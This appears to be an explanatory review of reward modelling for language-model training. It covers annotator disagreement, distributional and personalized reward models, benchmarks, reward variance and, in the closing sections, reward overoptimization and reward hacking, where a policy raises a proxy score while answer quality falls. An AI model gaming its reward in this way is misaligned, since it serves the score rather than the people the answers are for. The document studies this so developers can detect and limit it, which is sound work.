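When each group supplied the same number of ratings, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are small, but they show that the choice of annotators can change a model's behaviour even when everyone rates the same responses.

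The method for combining ratings made a bigger difference. The last column below estimates how many ratings each method left, based on the size of the dataset:

| Method | Change in toxicity | Ratings left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One random rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | about 260 |

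Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But they don't report matching the sizes of the training sets, and keeping every rating left about three times as many ratings as majority vote did. The poor result for unanimous ratings could easily be due to how few there were.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging used no more ratings than majority voting and still did almost as well as keeping everything. Majority voting probably did worse because it works badly on a five-point scale. If three people give a 2, a 3 and a 5, there is no majority, and the method picks one of the three at random. That would explain why voting barely beat a single random rating. An average keeps some information from all three people. The experiment is good evidence against taking the most common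 of three ratings on a five-point scale. It is weaker evidence that keeping minority opinions separate improves a model, since averaging also merges them and did almost as well.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two, so the five-point reduction was 22% larger than the binary one. But Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by converting the original ratings, and they dropped neutral ratings from the binary version. The binary scale may have done worse partly because it had less data, and people might also have answered differently if they had seen only two options.

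In a final experiment, the team combined the toxicity and emotional-awareness data. Training with DPO on both reduced toxicity by 0.159, about a third less than training on toxicity alone did, and didn't significantly improve emotional awareness compared with training on either quality alone. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used the ratings as rewards, reduced toxicity by only 0.020.

All these comparisons use an AI judge and define success as lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness. None measures whether the tuned models satisfied the people whose ratings majority voting would have overruled. A model could become less toxic under every method and still give a minority of users answers they dislike, so testing for pluralism would require asking those users.

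## Can a reward model represent disagreement?

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, so a small gap between two responses can mean that people disagree sharply or that most people have little preference. A distributional reward model instead outputs a range of possible rewards, which represents how differently people value the response. Developers can also keep the single number but make it depend on who is asking. Both approaches need more information from annotators than one choice per pair of responses.

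### A mean and a spread for each response

The most common distributional model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, which together describe a normal distribution (a bell curve). Picking a person at random then amounts to drawing one reward from each response's curve, and that person prefers A if A's draw is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

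$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $v$. Suppose A's mean is 0.8 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.4, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If both are 1.5, it predicts 65%.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. If the two draws differ by less than 0.5, the model counts the person as calling a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. For a mean gap of 0.8, this gives:

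| Spread of each response | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 59% | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 19% | 17% | 13% | 14% |

With the wide spread, one person in seven strongly prefers B, even though the average gap is the same. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and these predictions:

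$$L = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who gave label $k$, and $q_k$ is the predicted share. In training, Zhang and colleagues also let the two draws be positively correlated when many annotators call a tie, because someone who dislikes one of two similar responses usually dislikes the other.

To flag contested pairs, they compute $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ tuned on 500 separate pairs. A lower value is a stronger warning, since it means that the spreads $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are wider relative to the gap between $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair, with strong preferences on both sides, gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen pair from the rest.

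| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, trained on choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for each of five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

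On MultiPref, the new model's AUROC is 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, with no loss of accuracy. On HelpSteer2, it is 0.10 higher. The model trained only on choices follows an earlier design by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and preference strength.

A warning score with an AUROC of 0.615 is still weak. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are contested in this sense. If the scores of contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the fifth of all pairs with the highest warning scores would catch about a third of the contested ones. Five out of six flags would be false alarms.

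The baseline also did worse than chance, which makes the improvement look larger. A developer who noticed this could reverse the warning, flagging large gaps instead of small ones, and reach 0.542. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so reversing its warning would give 0.600, almost as good as the mean-and-variance model's score.

### Why choices alone don't determine the spread

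Suppose that annotators only say which response they prefer, and 84% choose A. Two quite different descriptions fit this equally well:

| | Mean of A | Mean of B | Spread of A | Spread of B | Prefer A | Find B better by more than 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 84% | 0.6% |
| Strong disagreement | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 84% | 6.7% |

Every number in the lower description is three times as large, so the ratio inside $\Phi$ stays at 1, and we can't tell the two descriptions apart by collecting more choices. Fang and colleagues prove that, across a whole dataset, adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number, leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

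Rescaling everything by the same factor would be fairly harmless, because the most contested responses would still have the widest spreads. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so by the same algebra each prompt can have a different multiplier. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether people disagree more about disciplining a pet than about gold and silver necklaces. In practice, one network scores every prompt, which limits how freely the multiplier can vary, but the choices still don't determine its right value. Zhang and colleagues' graded labels provide the missing unit, provided that everyone means the same thing by "much better".

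Fang and colleagues supply it with anchors, which are two fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ for judging a response by itself. If a share $q_1$ of people would put the response above the lower threshold and a share $q_2$ above the higher one, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1, \qquad \text{where } z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$$

Suppose "acceptable" starts at 0 and "good" starts at 2. If 84% of people find a response at least acceptable and 16% find it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Two thresholds are enough because the mean and the spread are the only unknowns.

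The training loss adds the error on these labels, which sort responses into low, middle and high quality, to a soft-label loss on preferences. The table shows how often 3-billion-parameter Llama models picked the better response on RewardBench after training on two of their four datasets:

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
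| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| With anchors from the Skywork reward model | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, adding a spread made little difference, and the learned spreads were strongly correlated with the means. Anchors weakened that correlation, and using half of the anchor labels gave most of the benefit.

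However, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from AI models rather than people. They had Skywork or a DeepSeek model score each response, then divided the scores into three bands. The proof requires the share of people who would rate a response above each threshold, which a single AI score can't provide. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard the AI's label is to predict from the text. The labels could also raise accuracy by passing on a stronger model's judgement, which the models without anchors didn't receive. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the advantage was much smaller. After training on HelpSteer3, the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 61.4% and the Bradley-Terry model 60.9%. After training on MultiPref, the anchored model was slightly behind (58.2% against 59.3%). These benchmarks record one preferred response per pair, so they don't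 test whether the spread matches how much people disagree.

### How many people does it take to see a spread?

Anchors from people would be a better test, but each response would need several raters, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate of how people split on any one item. If 75% of people prefer A, a panel of four will be unanimous 32% of the time and split evenly 21% of the time. The 95% margin of error on that 75% is about 27 percentage points with 10 raters, 13 with 40 and 8 with 100.

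Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026, *Forest vs Tree*). They found that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough for a test that accounts for disagreement, almost always with more than 10 raters per item instead of the usual three to five.

They got this result by simulation. They fitted distributions of answers to real datasets, then drew labels for a human panel and for two models. Model A answers exactly as the human population does, while 30% of model B's answer distribution is noise. The question is how many labels it takes to show reliably that A is better. Pandita and colleagues measured this once by comparing majority answers and once by comparing the full distributions of answers:

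| Type of item | Majority answers: labels needed | Raters per item | Full distributions: labels needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

A developer who wants only the majority view should usually buy more items, while one who wants the range of opinion should buy more raters per item. The rater numbers are the ones that gave the clearest result at each budget, and fewer might also have worked. With 500 labels and 80 raters per conversation, there are only six conversations, which can hardly cover everything people ask a chatbot.

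The simulation also treats each label as if it came from a new person, while real raters label many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real raters and tracked them across items. For the chatbot conversations, the best number of raters for comparing distributions rose from 40 to 100. For the toxic comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed to compare majority answers rose from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 labels from different people.

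All these figures are for test data. A reward model can learn from a few labels per pair, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, because it pools labels across similar pairs, but checking that it has learned the right spread of labels takes far larger panels. Zhang and colleagues tested their model against the same three to five annotators per pair, so chance splits in these small panels also lowered its AUROC.

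### Two cheaper ways to use disagreement

Developers who can't afford more annotators can have a language model simulate them. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked Llama 3 70B ten times which of two responses was better, with some randomness in its answers. If $k$ of the $n$ judgements favour the first response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gives 0. The reward model then trains on the human label with the margin loss that Meta used for Llama 2, so unanimous pairs get larger reward gaps than contested ones.

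In a test of this, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the margin raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. With so few pairs, the improvement could be due to chance. The test also relied on guesses about other people's preferences instead of measuring them directly.

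When the margin is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, which still widens the gap between the two scores on a contested pair without limit. The formula also ignores which response the ten judgements favoured. If the human label is A and all ten favour B, the margin is 1, and training most strongly reinforces a label that may well be a mistake. The ten judgements come from one language model, so they measure that model's uncertainty, which may not resemble disagreement among people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can imitate human variety is mixed.

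Reliability weighting uses the votes of real annotators but gives some votes more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has a hidden true label (A, B or a tie) and that annotators report it with errors. Their method alternates between two steps. It estimates how probable each true label is, given the votes and the annotators' current error rates. Then it recalculates each annotator's error rates from those probabilities. When the numbers settle, it drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie and gives each remaining pair a weight of

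$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big), \qquad s = 1 - H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, which is 0 for a unanimous pair and 1 for an even split. The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and four equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for 3–1 and 0.50 for 2–2. Even the most contested pair that survives keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

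Dropping pairs therefore has a larger effect than the weights do. The method classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each when every vote counts equally. Huang and colleagues tuned policies on the remaining pairs without a separate reward model. An AI judge then compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests. After correction for length, a Llama model's win rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO, 37.5% with the inferred labels alone, and 38.3% with the weights as well.

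Scores also improved in most of the other comparisons. The largest gains were for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, but on HelpSteer2 this was partly because ordinary SimPO did so badly. On the same requests without the length correction, ordinary SimPO lowered Llama's win rate from 31.6% before tuning to 12.3%, and reliability weighting raised it only to 25.6%. A few other scores fell by about a point or less.

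### Noise or information?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from two datasets that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and they built a model to predict it. Huang and colleagues used the same datasets but treat much of the disagreement as error to be filtered out. They say the hidden true preference in their calculation is a statistical device and doesn't imply one objectively correct answer, but the calculation has no separate place for a legitimate minority view.

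Suppose most annotators like detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones. If length decides most pairs, the method will learn that this person usually votes against the "true" label. Their vote for a short answer then counts as evidence that the long one is better. Such extreme cases are probably rare, since most MultiPref annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the very low scores to people who had labelled few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so its scores are for positions in the list of ratings, and a low score may not describe any actual person.

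The better benchmark results don't settle the dispute. A policy that gives everyone the same answer can learn little from a pair that splits people evenly, so removing such pairs may well improve its typical answer, whether the split came from careless clicking or deeply held values. AI judges are also a poor test of what a minority loses. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in MultiPref about as often when people's preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

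Filtering is reasonable when people waver or misread the task, but it hides a real conflict from the developer when different people consistently give opposing answers. The margin method and reliability weighting have different purposes but similar effects in practice. Both give contested pairs less influence on training than unanimous ones, and neither records which pairs were contested.

### Rewards for a particular person

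Part of a wide spread in scores may be predictable from who the user is. If one user always prefers short answers and another long ones, a reward model that is given information about the user can score answers confidently for each of them. The reward $r(x,y)$ then becomes $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ describes the user. This can explain stable differences between people, but not inconsistency in one person's judgments.

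*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of points that user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that covered these points and one that avoided them, and the reward model has to pick the one that covered them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's needs, giving 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 to those that covered the points and 1.4 to 1.5 to those that avoided them.

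The best tested model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which reached 75.9% in its best subject area. But the models received no information about the user in the main test, so a score well above 50% must come from something that makes the matching answers better in general. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal wishes overlap with common ones. Their ratings support this, since the matching answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness. The headline accuracy therefore measures a model's general judgement more than its skill at personalization.

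Adding ten of the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate, much as raw personal details did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Training a separate model to turn this history into a list of the user's likely wishes, and giving the reward model that list instead, restored accuracy and often raised it above the score without any history. Reward models designed for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, but the benchmark puts some of them at a disadvantage because they learn from several judgements by the same user, and it has only one question per user.

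A reward model can also learn facts about its annotators that have little to do with their values. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained ordinary reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. For each pair of responses, they compared the probability the models gave to the human's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. A large difference means the models had memorized the pair instead of learning a general rule.

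In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which of 21 language models had written each response. In the other dataset, Community, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. A personalized model could use the recruitment wave as a shortcut and appear to have learned what less educated people want. Memorized pairs were also mostly easy ones, where users had a clear favourite. On controversial political topics in PRISM, the models tended to be only moderately successful, whether or not they had trained on the pair. These findings are correlations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was left out of only five subsets.

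To learn personal rewards, developers need several judgements from each person and an identifier that links them. Suppose someone picks the shorter answer 70% of the time. A guess at their taste would be right 70% of the time if based on one choice, 84% if based on the majority of five, and 95% if based on the majority of fifteen. These figures are for a single taste, and most people have many. PRISM has about 41 preference pairs per user and Community has about 178, although pairs from the same conversation overlap.

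Different people also need to judge some of the same pairs, or the model can't separate the effect of an unusual person from that of an unusual question. Written reasons would help too, since a stated preference is easier to apply to a new prompt than a list of past choices. Demographic labels are cheaper to collect but a weak substitute, because Ali and colleagues found that most disagreement occurs within demographic groups. All of this means storing more personal information about annotators and users.

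### What should a policy do with a spread?

A policy still has to give one answer at a time, so the developer has to decide what the spread means for the reward. Take a bold answer and a safe one:

| | Mean | Spread | Reward at the 10th percentile | People with a reward above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold answer | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.56 | 69% |
| Safe answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 95% |

Maximizing the average favours the bold answer. Protecting the people who would like an answer least favours the safe one. Fang and colleagues tried this kind of caution by selecting among several answers with the reward

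$$r_q = \mu + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\sigma$$

where $q$ is the chosen percentile. Lower percentiles selected better answers on average, according to a larger reward model that served as the reference. That suggests that a wide spread can signal an unreliable score. It doesn't show that caution is fair to people who disagree, since the reference was a single reward too.

A mean and a spread also may not show who gains and who loses. Suppose that information about a grant is worth 6 points to 20% of users and −1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 2.8. An answer worth −5.2 points to 20% of users and 1.8 points to the rest has the same mean and standard deviation. A bell curve puts the 10th percentile at about −3.2 for both, so a cautious policy would avoid the grant information as if it seriously harmed someone. A model that predicts the probability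 of each rating, like the five-rating model on HelpSteer2, can distinguish the two answers.

The policy could also respond to disagreement by asking what the user meant, covering several views, or following a fixed rule, such as refusing whenever some people consider a request unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the spread to find such cases during training, so that developers can remove them or handle them separately. But a policy that responds to disagreement in these ways may score lower on the usual tests. Zhang and colleagues used their five-rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different answer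 in five of those.

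## Does a higher reward-model score mean a better answer?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs where it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy predicts fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers, but much less well what happens when a policy trains on the scores. With enough optimization, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

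### How accurate can a reward model be?

If each test label comes from one annotator, no reward model can reach 100% accuracy, because it can't predict when that annotator will depart from the usual view. Suppose each pair of answers has a usual verdict, and each annotator independently gives that verdict with the same probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, the same formula as for one person's repeated judgements. If they agree 73% of the time, $q$ is about 0.84.

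A reward model that always gave the shared verdict would match 84% of the labels. This is higher than the agreement between two people because only the labels would contain errors.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. As with repeated judgements, a mix of obvious pairs and coin tosses would lower the ceiling, here to 73%. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs puts it somewhere between the two, as long as annotators judge independently. So 84% is the most the ceiling could be. (A reward model that knew who had labelled each pair could do better.)

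The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. These rates imply ceilings of at most 84% and 87%, respectively.

An earlier study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), helps show which end of the range is more realistic. Single annotators matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators matched them 77% of the time. The majority should match 78% of the time if all pairs were equally hard and the researchers were as reliable as the annotators, but only 72% of the time if every pair were either obvious or a coin toss. The observed 77% is close to 78%, so the ceiling for those summaries was probably nearer to 83% than to 72%.

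Majority labels also make a better test. With $q = 0.84$, a majority of three matches the shared verdict 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 93%.

### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks can avoid most of this problem by using questions where one answer is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that no public test had used. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column gives the results of the best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

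| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad responses | How the team checked | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two AI judges had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote of model answers, then by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply or refuse when they shouldn't | Rubrics, then by hand | 96.7% |
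| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different request | Checked the method, not each item | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with many right ones | By hand | 81.2% |

The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among right answers. If it gave "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5, the order would be correct, but a policy trained on these scores would mostly learn to say "red".

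The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and the Skywork model's is 84.1%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. In June 2026, the Skywork model was still the strongest of the earlier systems that *Skill-RM* (2026) used for comparison, ahead of a rubric-based system at 82.3%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs reaches 96.0% on RM-Bench, an older test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Personalized RewardBench* showed that such scores don't carry over to individual tastes.

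Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per question on seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and general requests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results across the seven tests. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less useful for choosing among the top few.

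In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher benchmark score made little difference, although a very low one was a warning sign. The team tuned one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this stage, and a version tuned with DPO averaged 60.3. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level.

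A reward model's lineage mattered more than its benchmark score. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy, even though Llama Instruct and the policy share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models also did worse if their training prompts differed from those used for tuning. Weakening the drift penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

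### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the push towards the good answer is proportional to the gap between the scores, so it is 40 times weaker with the second model.

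Multiplying all the rewards by 40 would fix this example. It wouldn't help much if the reward model already gave widely different scores to responses that the policy never writes, and nearly equal scores to the ones it does write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

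Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the reward model's scores for two responses that the policy $\pi$ gives to the same prompt. The training time needed to improve the average answer by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The bound applies whether improvement is measured by true quality or by the reward model's score.

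They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely wrong one can be fast. The wrong one only has to score a single excellent response much higher than all the others. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the starting policy. Both proofs use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

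Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated ArmoRM, the reward model with prompt-dependent weights, as the true measure of quality and used it to label training pairs. The reward models they trained on these pairs differed in how many came from the policy itself. They also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between scores. All rewards were on a common scale.

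| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened copy improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. The advantage didn't last because, with longer training, the quality gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

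After one pass of training, the improvement in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the team deliberately included a reward model with perfect accuracy but low reward variance. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the improvement.

Developers will probably find the comparison between the first and third rows most useful. On a benchmark made of other models' responses, the third reward model would rank well above the first, although the third is less accurate on the responses the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. This might also explain the effect of lineage in *RewardBench 2*, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance.

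### Which mistakes matter

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify mistakes by what they do to the policy. In the simplest version of their theory, training raises the log-odds score (logit) that the policy assigns to response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's average reward. A response gains only if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if the policy already gives it often.

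In the earlier question about atmospheric gases, suppose the policy correctly names argon 1% of the time, gives an otherwise good answer with carbon dioxide in third place 30% of the time, and writes something useless the rest of the time. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The push on the argon answer is $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$, and the push on the carbon dioxide answer is $0.3 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times as strong. The policy soon gives the carbon dioxide answer almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and little push towards argon remains.

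Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the carbon dioxide answer at −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the argon answer is above it. The mistake has removed the detour. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They sort mistakes as follows:

| Mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually none, unless the response is the best one |
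| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Almost none |
| A low score for a mediocre response the policy gives often | Can speed up learning |
| A middling score for a bad response the policy gives often | Can slow down learning |
| The highest score for a bad response | Can teach the policy to give it |

The theory covers a single prompt and ignores the randomness of sampling. To test it in practice, Shang and colleagues devised harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They tuned four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM to measure quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They saw similar trends when they computed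 accuracy on *RewardBench 2* and when a GPT model judged the answers.

With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The tests therefore don't show that accuracy is useless, but they give developers little reason to rely on it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) takes it as established that accuracy on a fixed test differs from the quality of the tuned policy.

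The same theory applies to rubrics that give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When the model could already satisfy one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one if it got half a point for each, but learned both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward usually worked. In some cases, partial credit worked better.

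### When a higher score makes answers worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can raise a reward model's score before the quality of answers falls. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a policy's answers for a proxy's score and graded the results with the gold model.

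The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(a - b\sqrt{K}\big), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(a - b \log \sqrt{K}\big)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The term with $a$ is the gain from picking answers that the proxy likes, and the term with $b$ is what its errors cost. For best-of-$n$ selection,

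$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and the gain peaks where $\sqrt{K} = a/2b$, at a height of $a^2/4b$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, this gives:

| Answers per prompt | $K$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

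Choosing from 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible gain, and achieving all of it takes 147. Generating more than 147 costs the developer more and makes the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Overoptimization in this sense starts at the peak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a stricter definition of the related term "reward hacking", under which the optimized policy must be worse than the one it started from. In the example, meeting that definition would take more than 24 million answers per prompt.

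Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score, so the answers would keep improving.

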